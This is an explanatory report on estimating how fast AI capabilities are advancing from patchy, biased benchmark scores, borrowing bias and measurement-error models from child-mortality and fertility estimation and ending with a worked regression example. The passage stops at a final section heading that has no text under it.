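# Estimating the rate of AI progress from uneven benchmark data: separating the trend from measurement error

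## Why the rate of AI progress has to be estimated

The rate of AI progress is how fast the capability of the best AI models rises. It can't be measured directly, so it has to be inferred from the test results that developers, universities and independent testers publish, each choosing which models to test and which tests to use. Plotting these scores against dates is not enough to establish the rate, because tests stop being useful within a year or two, most models have no results on most tests, and one model can get very different scores on the same test depending on who runs it and how.

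Forecasters extrapolate the rate of AI progress, and people who expect AI to speed up its own development watch for a jump in it. Since the autumn of 2026, the rate has also mattered for policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for common limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his colleague Kaplan (2026) considered one measure on which such limits could be based.

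### Benchmarks and their short lives

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The frontier consists of the models that were the most capable when released, so a chart of the frontier leaves out all other released models. It also leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, which outsiders cannot see, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges.

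The simplest way to estimate a rate is to plot the record scores on one benchmark, but this stops working as scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. For years the natural choice was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of roughly 16,000 questions. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, where blind guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Scores then rose slowly, and companies eventually stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key cannot score much above 93%.

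The table below compares the MMLU scores of three OpenAI models with their values on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks, which it combines into a single scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | MMLU score | ECI (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
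| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7% | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 90.2% | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) |

On MMLU the second step is smaller than the first, 1.5 points against 2.3. On the index it is more than three times as large, 8.7 against 2.6. Someone reading the rate off the MMLU chart would have reported a slowdown just when these models were gaining most. (The index is an estimate too, and the 2.6-point step lies well inside its error. The 8.7-point step does not.)

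Something similar happens at the bottom of a benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Between the floor and the ceiling, scores can move very fast. When the hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The model scored 98% on a revised version of the problem set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This rise of more than 90 points in fourteen months reflects both how closely the problems were bunched in difficulty and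 how much the models improved, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these effects.

Ho and colleagues put the useful life of most recent benchmarks at one to two years, after which a benchmark is usually called saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores no longer differ by more than statistical noise and are close to the highest level yet observed. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined, and more often in the older ones.

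### A mostly empty table

Any series longer than a year or two therefore has to combine several benchmarks, and joining two benchmarks requires models that have been tested on both. Such overlap is scarce, partly because developers report so many different benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 in 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Ho and colleagues assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about 19% of the 6,802 cells in the full table, or roughly seven scores per model. They had already dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A larger table from the summer of 2026, made for a Bayesian version of the Epoch index and including human test-takers, has entries in only 6% of its cells.

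The gaps also follow a pattern, because testers run new models on new benchmarks. Few people would pay to run a current model on WinoGrande, a common-sense quiz from 2019 that Ho and colleagues expect even the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 to ace. So benchmarks released years apart tend to have the fewest models in common, and those overlaps matter most for estimating a long trend.

The available scores differ in quality. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks in the 2025 dataset itself, such as FrontierMath, with a consistent setup for every model. It collected scores for the others, such as MMLU, from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold (the software that feeds a model its task and handles its replies) for every model. When a model had several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This rule is defensible, but it favours models that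 more people have tested.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, showed in 2026 how much a score can depend on the setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, with no change to the model, when staff let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it played. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gave the newer model's score as 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. With OpenAI's scaffold, the model scored 99.9%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Neither figure is a mistake, but 99.9% leaves almost no room on the benchmark to measure further progress, while 62.7% leaves more than a third of its range.

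### Separating the trend from the errors

Statisticians who face records like this one, among them the demographers who estimate child mortality from patchy surveys, split the problem in two. They begin from a latent trend, the true path of a quantity over time, which nobody observes. Here it is the path of the best AI models' capability. The process model is the part of the statistical model that describes how the latent trend moves: along a straight line, say, or along a line that bends once. The data model describes how each observation differs from the latent trend. For benchmark results it fits on one line:

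> observed score = link(true capability, benchmark) + source bias + random error

The link converts a model's capability into its expected score on a particular benchmark. It has to differ between benchmarks, since the same model may get 90% on an easy one and 5% on a hard one. It also has to be curved, since scores flatten out near the floor and the ceiling.

Source bias is a systematic error that all observations from one source share. A company that always publishes the best of several configurations has a positive bias relative to a tester who fixes one configuration in advance. Random error varies from one observation to the next. The observation variance measures its size and may differ by source. A tester who runs every question ten times will usually have a smaller observation variance than a tester who runs each question once.

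Part of the random error is sampling error, which comes from testing on a finite number of questions or attempts. The standard error of a score *s* (as a fraction) on *n* independent questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.6 points on 1,000. Akhtar and colleagues base their measure of saturation on this formula, but replace *n* with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

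Everything else is non-sampling error, which comes from differences in prompts, tools, grading and reporting. The two ARC-AGI-3 figures for GPT-6 Astra differ by 37 points, and adding more puzzles would not close that gap. Some non-sampling error is haphazard and averages out over many scores, so it counts as random error. The part that recurs in every score from the same source is bias, which is harder to deal with because the error bar a tester computes from the number of questions does not include it.

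A single score can't be separated into these terms. A result of 70% could come from a strong model in an unhelpful setup or a weaker model in a helpful one. If two testers measure the same model, the gap between their results gives some information about the difference between their biases, but not about the size of either bias. To estimate each bias, the analyst has to choose a reference source and assume its bias is zero.

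### Level and rate

This report estimates the growth rate of the AI frontier, which is easily confused with the frontier's level or the capability of one model. A model's capability is measured by its score on an index. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. The level of the frontier is the score of the best model at a given date. In the same data it was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra then raised it to 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The growth rate is the number of points that the level gains in a year. Epoch AI puts it at 14 since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The rate for models without step-by-step reasoning was 6.

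A new record does not necessarily mean that progress has sped up. Astra's value of 166 was the highest so far, but it was also very close to the existing trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for 3 September, about when Astra came out. This comparison is accurate to about a point at best, because estimates for existing models can change. GPT-5.6 Sol is at 162 in Lee's figures, about a point higher than before, presumably because new scores had entered the fit.

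The rate also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three and no sign of one in the fourth. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict text from a fixed collection before the later stages of training. It found that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. These results are compatible because they concern different quantities and partly different years, but they do not give a single rate of progress.

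Aiming at the rate has one great advantage, which is that a constant bias drops out. Suppose the published figures overstate the frontier by *b*₁ index points at time *t*₁ and by *b*₂ points at time *t*₂. Then, random error aside,

> estimated rate = true rate + (*b*₂ − *b*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

If every value is 3 points too high, the estimated rate is still right, even though the level is wrong. But if the overstatement grows from 0 to 3 points within a year, a true rate of 14 points a year looks like 17. Spread over three years, the same growth in bias adds only 1 point a year, so it distorts the rate less in a long series than in a short one. This makes an acceleration harder to detect early, because the data after the supposed change cover only a short period.

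Measurement drift is a change over time in the bias or variance of a source or benchmark. A combined record can drift even when no individual source does. If a strict tester supplied most of the early scores and a generous one supplies most of the later ones, the bias of the combined scores rises over time, even though each tester's bias is constant.

A subtler version of the problem arises because the link between capability and score is curved, so a bias that is constant in percentage points is not constant in capability. On the S-shaped link that Ho and colleagues use, the step in capability from a score of 95% to 98% is about eight times as large as the step from 50% to 53%. If a tester's scores are always three percentage points too high, and the data model doesn't subtract this bias before converting scores into capability, the overstatement of capability grows as models move from the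 middle of the benchmark towards its ceiling, and the estimated growth rate comes out too high.

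## Child mortality and fertility: where the method comes from

Demographers had to estimate rates of change from conflicting sources long before AI benchmarks existed, and child mortality is a good example. The under-five mortality rate is the probability that a newborn will die before the age of five if the death rates of a given year persist, usually expressed as deaths per 1,000 live births. In a country that registers every birth and death, statisticians can calculate the rate directly from those records. *Global estimation of child mortality using a Bayesian B-spline Bias-reduction model* (Alkema and New, 2014) reports that only about 50 countries have such a system.

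Elsewhere, most of the data come from interviews with mothers. In the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an international programme, interviewers ask women aged 15 to 49 for the birth date of every child they have had and, if the child has died, its age at death. Demographers call the rates computed from these full birth histories direct estimates. Many censuses, and surveys such as UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS), collect only the number of children each woman has had and the number still alive. Demographers convert these totals into yearly rates using fertility and mortality models, and call the results indirect estimates. Both kinds of estimate cover many years before the survey. The Cambodian DHS of 2005–2006, for example, covers 1979 to 2004. Several surveys may therefore provide estimates for the same year.

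Senegal's overlapping surveys disagree about child mortality. *Temporal models for demographic and global health outcomes in multiple populations* (Susmann, Alexander and Alkema, 2021) plots the country's data for 1950 to 2019 beside estimates from the United Nations Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation and from the Global Burden of Disease study, run by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). The two sets of estimates diverge because the groups include different data and model them differently. A later round of the IHME study, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (2025), estimates 43.0 deaths per 1,000 births in Senegal, with an interval from 41.6 to 44.4. Because the surveys disagree, an interval this narrow depends heavily on the model.

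### One form for many models

Researchers write such models in very different notation, which makes them hard to compare. Susmann and colleagues propose a general form and rewrite six existing models in it, among them models of maternal mortality and contraceptive use. Every model in this form has a process model and a data model. For the true value *η* in a given country and year, the process model is

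> *g*₁(*η*) = *g*₂(*X*, *β*) + *g*₃(*t*, *α*) + *a* + *ε*

The left side is the true value after a transformation. For death rates this is usually a logarithm, which turns a constant percentage decline into a straight line. The right side has four parts:

- The covariate part, *g*₂, predicts the value from related quantities *X*. A model of maternal mortality, for example, uses national income, fertility and the share of births with a skilled attendant.
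- The systematic part, *g*₃, is a curve whose shape the modeller chooses in advance. Contraceptive use should rise slowly, then faster, then level off, so its model has an S-curve here.
- The offset, *a*, is a fixed number from a separate calculation.
- The smoothing part, *ε*, takes up whatever the other parts leave unexplained, under a rule that limits how abruptly it can change.

A model need not use all four parts. Where a country has little data, the covariate and systematic parts largely determine the estimate.

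Susmann and colleagues give only a simple example of the data model, in which the observations scatter around the truth without bias, and leave a full notation to future work. One therefore has to look at individual models to see how they handle source bias and observation variance.

### The UN's model, step by step

The UN group adopted the model of Alkema and New, known as B3, for its 2013 estimates. It starts from one equation for each observation *y*:

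> log *y* = log *η* + *δ*

Here *η* is the true mortality rate for that country and year, and *δ* is the error. Because of the logarithms, the error is proportional: a *δ* of 0.1 means the observation is about 10% too high, whether the true rate is 20 or 200.

For complete registration data, *δ* has a mean of zero, so registration is the reference source, and the variance of *δ* covers only chance variation in the number of deaths. With *D* deaths, the standard error is about 1/√*D*, which is 5% for 400 deaths. Alkema and New set a minimum of 2.5%, the value for 1,600 deaths, however large the country.

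For surveys that yield a series of estimates, the error has more parts:

> mean of *δ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*z*
>
> variance of *δ* = *v*² + *ω*²

The recall period is the time between the survey and the year that an estimate refers to, and *z* is this period minus ten years. So *β*₀ is the survey's bias at ten years' recall, and *β*₁ is the change in bias for each additional year of recall. The variance is the sum of the sampling variance *v*² and a non-sampling variance *ω*², which the model estimates for each type of source. For all sources except DHS-type surveys, Alkema and New replaced the normal distribution with one that allows for more outliers.

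The slope *β*₁ matters most for the rate of change. Suppose true mortality falls by 4% a year, but women forget or omit more deaths the longer ago they happened, so each additional year of recall lowers the estimate by 1%. The survey will then show a decline of only 3% a year. Its bias differs between reference years even though all the interviews took place at about the same time.

A survey's bias can't be estimated from that survey alone. B3 therefore treats the biases of all surveys of one type as draws from a common distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from all countries together. For a new MICS survey, the model starts with the average bias of earlier MICS surveys and then adjusts it to fit the data. The estimated spread is large. If the true rate is 100, bias alone will probably put an indirect MICS estimate for five years before the survey between about 87 and 143 (a 90%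 interval). For indirect estimates generally, random error adds less to the uncertainty than these differences in bias between surveys, so interviewing more women would help only a little.

Many countries have no complete registration to compare their surveys with, so the level of their curves depends largely on an assumption about DHS bias. Alkema and New gave nearly all the parameters of the data model vague priors, but they gave the average bias of direct DHS estimates a tight one, centred at about 1.2% below the truth with a standard deviation of 0.6%. They based this prior on an analysis of the UN's own 2012 estimates. Individual DHS surveys can still deviate from the average.

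B3 models the latent trend with a spline, a smooth curve built from overlapping pieces, here spaced 2.5 years apart. The model penalises changes in the curve's slope. With the strongest penalty, the curve becomes a straight line on the log scale; with a weaker one, it can follow a stagnation or a sudden improvement. The model pools information across countries about how much the curves tend to bend, but not about levels or trends during the years with data, because Alkema and New didn't want a neighbour's progress to influence the estimates for a country with few surveys.

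Pakistan shows what the bias terms do. The 2006–2007 DHS gave lower mortality estimates than the country's sample registration system. The UN's previous method weighted all observations equally, so the survey lowered its curve. B3 follows the registration data and estimates a downward bias for the survey.

Moldova's registration data were incomplete and so understated mortality, but they showed it levelling off or even rising in the early 1990s. Alkema and New used two of these observations, the one for 1990 and the highest from 1991 to 1995, and assumed that both were complete to the same unknown degree. On the log scale, the unknown completeness cancels out of the difference between them, so the two observations inform the estimate of the trend but not of the level. The method works because a constant bias drops out of a rate, and it depends on completeness really having been the same in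 both years.

As a test, Alkema and New refitted the model using only data collected before 2006 and compared the results with their estimates from the full data. They looked at countries with high mortality and at the annual rate of decline from 1990 to 2005. In 9% of these countries the later estimate was above the earlier 90% interval, and in 3% it was below. A well-calibrated interval would miss about 5% on each side. The previous method had missed 16% and 6% in a similar test, so it had understated many countries' progress. (The yardstick is itself an estimate from B3, since nobody knows the true rates.)

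### The Global Burden of Disease model

The IHME model deals with the same problem in three stages. In the first stage of the 2017 version, as Susmann and colleagues describe it, the analysts regress observed mortality on income per person, women's years of schooling and the death rate from HIV among young children, with an extra term for each source. They then correct every observation by replacing its source's term with that of one or more reference sources that they judged more reliable. In the second stage, they predict mortality from the three covariates alone and smooth the remaining differences across years and neighbouring countries. In the third, they fit a flexible curve through the corrected observations, using an observation variance that they fix for each source.

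Both groups therefore correct for bias and give some sources more weight than others. B3 estimates the survey biases, the non-sampling variance and the trend together, so a survey that is inconsistent with the others affects all three estimates. The IHME analysts determine the corrections before fitting the final curve.

The models differ most after the last survey, where estimates depend on the process model alone. In the IHME model, the smoothing part tends back to zero when there are no data, so the projection returns to the path implied by income, schooling, HIV and the offset. B3 has no covariates and instead continues the country's recent trend, gradually moving it towards the global median rate of change. At each 2.5-year step, the expected change is the average of the country's previous change and the global median. If a country's mortality was falling by 8% a year and the global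 median was 4%, the expected decline would be about 6% a year in the next step, then 5%, then 4.5%.

When a country has recently made faster progress than its income and schooling would predict, B3 assumes the speed-up will persist for a while, whereas the IHME model treats it as a deviation that will fade. There are no surveys yet for those years to test which is right. Alkema and New chose the strength of the pull in B3 by checking which value best predicted data they had left out.

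### Fertility and the quality of sources

Fertility research goes further in explaining why some sources err more than others. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a given period. In *Estimating trends in the total fertility rate with uncertainty using imperfect data*, Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2012) studied this rate in seven West African countries, including Senegal. They used linear regression to estimate how an observation's bias and random error depend on its characteristics.

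Alkema and colleagues measured bias against the UN's published fertility estimates. The UN figures could be inaccurate as long as they were as likely to be too high as too low, so that the errors would average out. Relative to these figures, estimates with a recall period of five to ten years were 1.07 children higher than estimates with a shorter one. For recall periods longer than ten years, the difference was 1.30 children. Direct estimates were 0.45 children lower than indirect ones.

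Together, these effects can be larger than the changes demographers want to measure. For 1994, the regression implies that a direct estimate from a survey soon afterwards would be 0.44 children too low, and one from a survey more than ten years later would be 0.85 too high. The two estimates would differ by about 1.3 children even if neither survey had random error.

In Senegal, part of the reason is that a survey of women up to the age of 49 contains nobody who was 45 fifteen years earlier. Analysts had therefore filled in past birth rates at older ages from younger women's rates and from recent age patterns. These filled-in rates tended to be much higher than rates observed directly. Alkema and colleagues point out that their regression corrected this bias even though nobody had built knowledge of it into the regression.

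The regression also showed that bias rose by 0.02 children per year of observation, which adds up to a false increase of 0.6 children over thirty years. For observations with more than a year's recall, the standard deviation of the random error was 0.42 children for data collected before 1995 and 0.23 for data collected later. With a recall period of up to a year, the figures were 0.74 and 0.55. The final fit gave more weight to observations with less error.

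Liu and Raftery (2020), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values in Probabilistic Projections*, extended the approach to 201 countries and built it into the UN's model for projecting fertility. They modelled bias and error variance using only the source and the estimation method, because further indicators did not improve the results. Nigeria, where fertility was about six children per woman in the early 2000s, is an example of how much the sources can differ. The table gives some of their estimates for Nigeria, in children per woman.

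| Source and kind of estimate | Bias | Standard deviation of error | Observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DHS, direct | +0.11 | 0.38 | 28 |
| DHS, cohort | −0.48 | 0.46 | 10 |
| MICS, indirect | +0.20 | 1.35 | 15 |
| Malaria Indicator Survey, indirect | +0.75 | 1.09 | 30 |
| Nigerian national surveys, cohort | −1.18 | 0.29 | 2 |

(Cohort estimates use the births of a generation of women instead of the births in a period.) The national surveys in the last row have the smallest random error and the largest bias. Judging sources by scatter alone would favor these surveys, although they miss more than one child in six. The indirect MICS estimates have little bias but are so noisy that a single one provides almost no information. Some of these values are based on very few observations, so the regression has to draw on the other sources to estimate them.

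Allowing for these errors hardly changed the predictions themselves. Liu and Raftery fitted the model to data from before 2005 and predicted fertility for the following decade. The average error fell only from 0.250 to 0.242 children per woman, but the 95% intervals contained 92.1% of the later UN estimates, up from 80.1% under the old method. The old intervals were much too narrow because they ignored uncertainty about past fertility. A 2022 update of the UN's fertility software, described in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (2022), includes the method and lets users add other indicators of data quality.

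The weak point is the reference, because all the biases in the table are differences from UN estimates and change when the UN revises them. The UN's 2008 revision put Nigerian fertility at 5.67 children per woman for 2000–2005 and 5.32 for 2005–2010. The 2017 revision raised these figures to 6.05 and 5.91, which reduced the decline between the two periods from 0.35 children to 0.14. More survey data would not expose an error in the UN estimates if the analysts continued to measure every survey against them.

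### How HIV changed the surveys' bias

The HIV epidemic caused large measurement drift in child mortality estimates. Surveys can only interview living mothers, and Walker, Hill and Zhao (2012), in *Child Mortality Estimation: Methods Used to Adjust for Bias due to AIDS*, explain why this leads to an underestimate. Before treatment became common, more than 60% of children with HIV died before the age of five, and many of their mothers died too, so surveys were especially likely to miss children at high risk of death. The bias was negligible before the epidemic, grew as more mothers died, and should shrink as treatment keeps mothers and children alive.

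Hallett and colleagues measured the effect directly in Manicaland, Zimbabwe, where they had followed a population since 1998 and recorded children's deaths during the study. In 2005 they collected ordinary birth histories from the surviving women and compared the two records. The survivors' reports understated under-five mortality by 9.8%.

For national surveys, Walker and colleagues had to calculate the bias with a model. The table shows their estimates of how much three surveys understated under-five mortality, by recall period.

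| Survey | 1–5 years before | 6–10 years before | 11–15 years before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zimbabwe, 2005 | 14.8% | 26.5% | 19.1% |
| Zambia, 2007 | 5.3% | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| Lesotho, 2004 | 11.0% | 11.1% | 1.1% |

If the true rate in Zimbabwe had stayed at 100, the 2005 survey would have shown about 81, then 74, then 85, a fall followed by a rise. A bias that changes linearly with the recall period, as in B3, can't reproduce this pattern. Alkema and New used a modified method for countries with high HIV prevalence.

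The surveys don't contain the information needed for a correction, because the missing mothers are missing from all of them. The UN group took it from projections of each country's epidemic by UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. These give the number of births to mothers with HIV in each year and the number of infected children. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. It divides each year's births into three groups: children of mothers without HIV, uninfected children of mothers with HIV, and infected children.
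2. It applies a death rate to each group. For infected children, the probability of dying before the age of five is 62.5%, a figure from studies that followed such children.
3. It estimates how many of the mothers were still alive at the time of the survey. The model assumes that mothers with HIV gave birth four years after infection, and only 14% of them are alive ten years after the birth.
4. It compares the mortality that the surviving mothers would report with the mortality of all the children. The shortfall is the bias, and dividing the survey's figure by one minus the bias gives the corrected rate.

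In Zimbabwe, a reported rate of 73.5 for six to ten years before the survey becomes 73.5 / (1 − 0.265) = 100. The UN group corrected 49 surveys from 17 countries this way in 2010. This calculation applies to direct estimates. For indirect estimates, Quattrochi, Salomon and colleagues simulated populations with HIV to measure the bias and built a separate model to correct it (*Measuring and correcting bias in indirect estimates of under-5 mortality*, 2019).

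The epidemic also violated the process model's assumption that mortality changes gradually. Child mortality can rise steeply as HIV spreads and drop within about a year once mothers receive drugs that prevent transmission. A smoother would flatten both changes. *Child Mortality Estimation: Accelerated Progress in Reducing Global Child Mortality* (2012) describes how the UN group avoided this by subtracting the AIDS deaths that UNAIDS had estimated, smoothing the remaining mortality, and then adding the AIDS deaths back.

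IHME's researchers chose not to correct for the missing mothers. Alkema and You (2012), in *Child Mortality Estimation: A Comparison of UN IGME and IHME Estimates*, quote the reasons the IHME researchers gave in 2010. They accepted that there was a downward bias, but thought each step of the correction was so uncertain that the result might be badly misleading. They also wanted estimates to rest on observed data rather than on models imposed on the data.

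This objection has some merit. For Namibia, Walker and colleagues estimated a bias of 11.5% for the five years before the survey, while an earlier model by Hallett and colleagues had given 6% for a slightly later period. If 6% is right, the UN's corrected figure is about as much too high as the uncorrected figure is too low. For Zimbabwe, however, the two models gave 14.8% and 13%, and either correction is far better than none. Leaving the data uncorrected assumes that the bias is zero, which the Manicaland study had shown to be false. This assumption is especially harmful when estimating a trend, because the bias was changing.

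The correction made no allowance for treatment after birth. This omission mattered little for surveys before 2008, but applying the same correction to later surveys would add deaths that had not happened and make the decline in mortality look too slow.

### What the method needs

The method depends on five conditions: a population that persists, several measurements for the same year, a scale with a fixed physical meaning, a reference source, and sources that aren't changed by how people use them. Demographers can't take any of these conditions entirely for granted.

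The safest assumption is that the scale is fixed. A death in 1960 counts the same as a death in 2020, and 100 deaths per 1,000 births means the same in Senegal as in the Netherlands. Benchmark scores have no such fixed unit. Even in demography, though, many observations depend partly on models. Indirect estimates assume a pattern of mortality by age, and the filled-in birth rates for older women in Senegal show how wrong assumptions about age patterns can be.

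Enough of a population remains after 15 years that an interviewer in 2005 can still ask about 1990. But only people who survived and stayed in the country can answer, and with HIV, the difference between them and the 1990 population quickly became important. War can have a similar effect. Alkema and New did not think the data for the Democratic Republic of Congo and Somalia represented those countries' past, and held mortality constant through the years of conflict.

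Overlap varies a great deal. Pakistan has many data series on child mortality, while Papua New Guinea has five. The Gambia had never had a Demographic and Health Survey when Alkema and colleagues estimated fertility in West Africa, and its 95% intervals were about twice as wide as those of the other countries (0.74 children against 0.35). Overlap is also low for recent years almost everywhere, because the later surveys that will cover those years haven't been done yet. The estimates are therefore weakest for the years that matter most for judging whether progress has just sped up or slowed down.

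Complete registration provides a good reference source, but the countries that most need the method don't have it. For those countries, analysts have to decide which other source to trust, and their choice can determine the trend. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* (2024), from the Global Burden of Disease study, uses complete birth histories as its reference where registration is missing, while the UN's estimates stay closer to less detailed sources. In the study's estimates for South Sudan, fertility fell from 5.98 children per woman in 2000 to 5.45 in 2021. In the UN's, it fell from 7.51 to 4.47, a decline almost six times as large.

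The last condition usually holds for surveys, since a mother gains little by misreporting a birth. But DHS interviewers have to ask extra questions about children born in the past five years, and recorded birth dates tend to shift to just before that limit, which lowers the fertility estimate for the most recent period. The condition failed badly in China, where many families under the one-child policy hid births from the authorities in the hope of having another child. A 1991 decree made local governments responsible for enforcing the policy, which gave officials a stronger reason to underreport births as well, and underreporting was particularly severe in the late 1990s. Liu and Raftery (2018) left China out of the preprint of their fertility paper because their method could not give good estimates for those years. The clearest evidence of the missing births was primary school enrolment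 several years later, which was typically much higher than the number of births the authorities had counted. The UN has used these enrolment figures to correct its estimates.

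## A worked example with two testers and four scores

Suppose the capability of the best AI model is 100 in year 0, 115 in year 1 and 130 in year 2, so the true growth rate is 15 points a year. An independent tester scores the best model in years 0 and 1, with no bias and a random error with a standard deviation (s.d.) of 2 points. The developers publish their own scores in years 1 and 2. These are 3 points too high on average, and their random error has an s.d. of 4 points.

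| Year | True capability | Independent tester | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | no score |
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 118 |
| 2 | 130 | no score | 133 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the random errors in these four scores all happen to be zero, so any mistake in the estimated rate comes from the bias. The analyst knows the two standard deviations but not the bias or the true values.

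An ordinary regression line treats all four scores alike. Its slope is

> Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *t* is the year, *y* the score, and a bar marks an average. The average year is 1, so the two scores from year 1 have no influence on the slope, which is (133 − 100) / 2 = 16.5 points a year. Each tester recorded growth of exactly 15 points between its own two scores. The extra 1.5 points a year arise because the line starts at an unbiased score and ends at an inflated one, so the bias of 3 points counts as growth over two years.

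### Weighting by inverse variance

An analyst can improve the estimate by giving the noisier source less weight. If the average of the two scores for year 1 puts weight *w* on the independent tester and 1 − *w* on the developers, its variance is 4*w*² + 16(1 − *w*)², which is smallest at *w* = 0.8. In general, the best weight for an unbiased observation is proportional to one divided by its variance. Here the weights are in the ratio 1/4 to 1/16, or four to one. The average then has an s.d. of 1.8, slightly lower than the independent tester's 2.

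The same weights work in a regression. With a weight of 4 on each independent score and 1 on each score from the developers, the average year becomes 0.7 and the average score becomes 111.1. The slope is 66.3 / 4.1, or about 16.2 points a year.

So weighting removes only 0.3 of the 1.5 points of error. The developers' scores count for less, but theirs is the only score for year 2, and a regression line depends heavily on its end points. If an independent score has *w* times the weight of a developers' score, the error in the slope is

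> 3 × 4*w* / (*w*² + 6*w* + 1)

This gives an error of 1.5 for equal weights and 1.2 for *w* = 4. Reducing the error to 0.1 would require a *w* of about 114, which means the developers' s.d. would be more than ten times the independent tester's. The formula gives the same result for *w* = 1/4 as for *w* = 4, so the estimate would still be 16.2 if the developers were the precise source and the independent tester the noisy one. This is because the error comes from the change of source between the start and the end of the series.

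Demographic models can have this weakness too. *Introducing the Normal-with-Optional-Shrinkage Data Model Class* (Alkema, Susmann and Ray, 2024) proposes a general data model and applies it to surveys of contraceptive use. The model adds up sampling error, an error whose variance depends on the type of survey, and an error for outliers. Each averages zero by default, although a modeller can add a bias. In Ethiopia, a Demographic and Health Survey put modern contraceptive use among married women at about 41% in 2019, while a Performance Monitoring for Action survey put it at 35% in 2021. The model deals with such gaps by letting the errors of successive Performance Monitoring for Action surveys be correlated, with an estimated correlation of 0.80. Correlated errors act like a temporary bias. If the developers' errors in the example had the same correlation, the weighted slope would fall from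 16.2 to 15.5, closer to the truth but still too high.

### Estimating the bias from the overlap

Both testers measured the best model of year 1. The gap between their scores, 118 − 115 = 3, is an estimate of the developers' bias relative to the independent tester. Subtracting 3 from both of the developers' scores makes the four scores 100, 115, 115 and 130. The slope through these points is 15, however they are weighted.

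The analyst could instead have added 3 points to the independent scores. All the levels would then be 3 points higher, but the slope would still be 15. So when biases are constant, the choice of reference source affects the level of the trend but not its growth rate.

Climate scientists had to make this kind of correction when sea temperature measurement shifted from ships to buoys. Ships that measure water in the engine room tend to warm it first, so they read about 0.1 °C higher than buoys. As buoys became more common, the record therefore showed too little warming. According to *Combining Statistical, Physical, and Historical Evidence to Improve Historical Sea-Surface Temperature Records*, biases in ship measurements had led researchers to underestimate warming between 2000 and 2014 by 0.064 °C per decade. The US agency NOAA corrected the record by raising the buoy readings. The climate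 website Skeptical Science reports that another group found the choice of which instrument to adjust made no appreciable difference to the trend.

Political pollsters overlap much more than AI testers do, because several often measure the same electorate in the same week. *Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling (preliminary report)* (2008) compared pairs of US polling organisations on every day when both had a result, and tested whether the average gap between their results differed from zero. Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* used five series of polls from the 2004 Australian campaign to estimate the pollsters' biases together with daily voter support.

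Without overlap, the example has no unique answer. If the developers' score for year 1 is missing, the remaining scores are 100, 115 and 133. One explanation is steady growth of 15 points a year and a bias of 3. Another is that the developers have no bias and growth sped up from 15 points in the first year to 18 in the second. Any combination in which the bias and the second year's growth add up to 18 fits the scores perfectly. An analyst will therefore find a bias if the process model is a straight line, or an acceleration if the data model has no bias.

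The effect of the bias also depends on which score is missing. Without the independent tester's score for year 1, the series would be 100, 118 and 133, and the same bias would make progress appear to slow from 18 points a year to 15.

### The price of the correction

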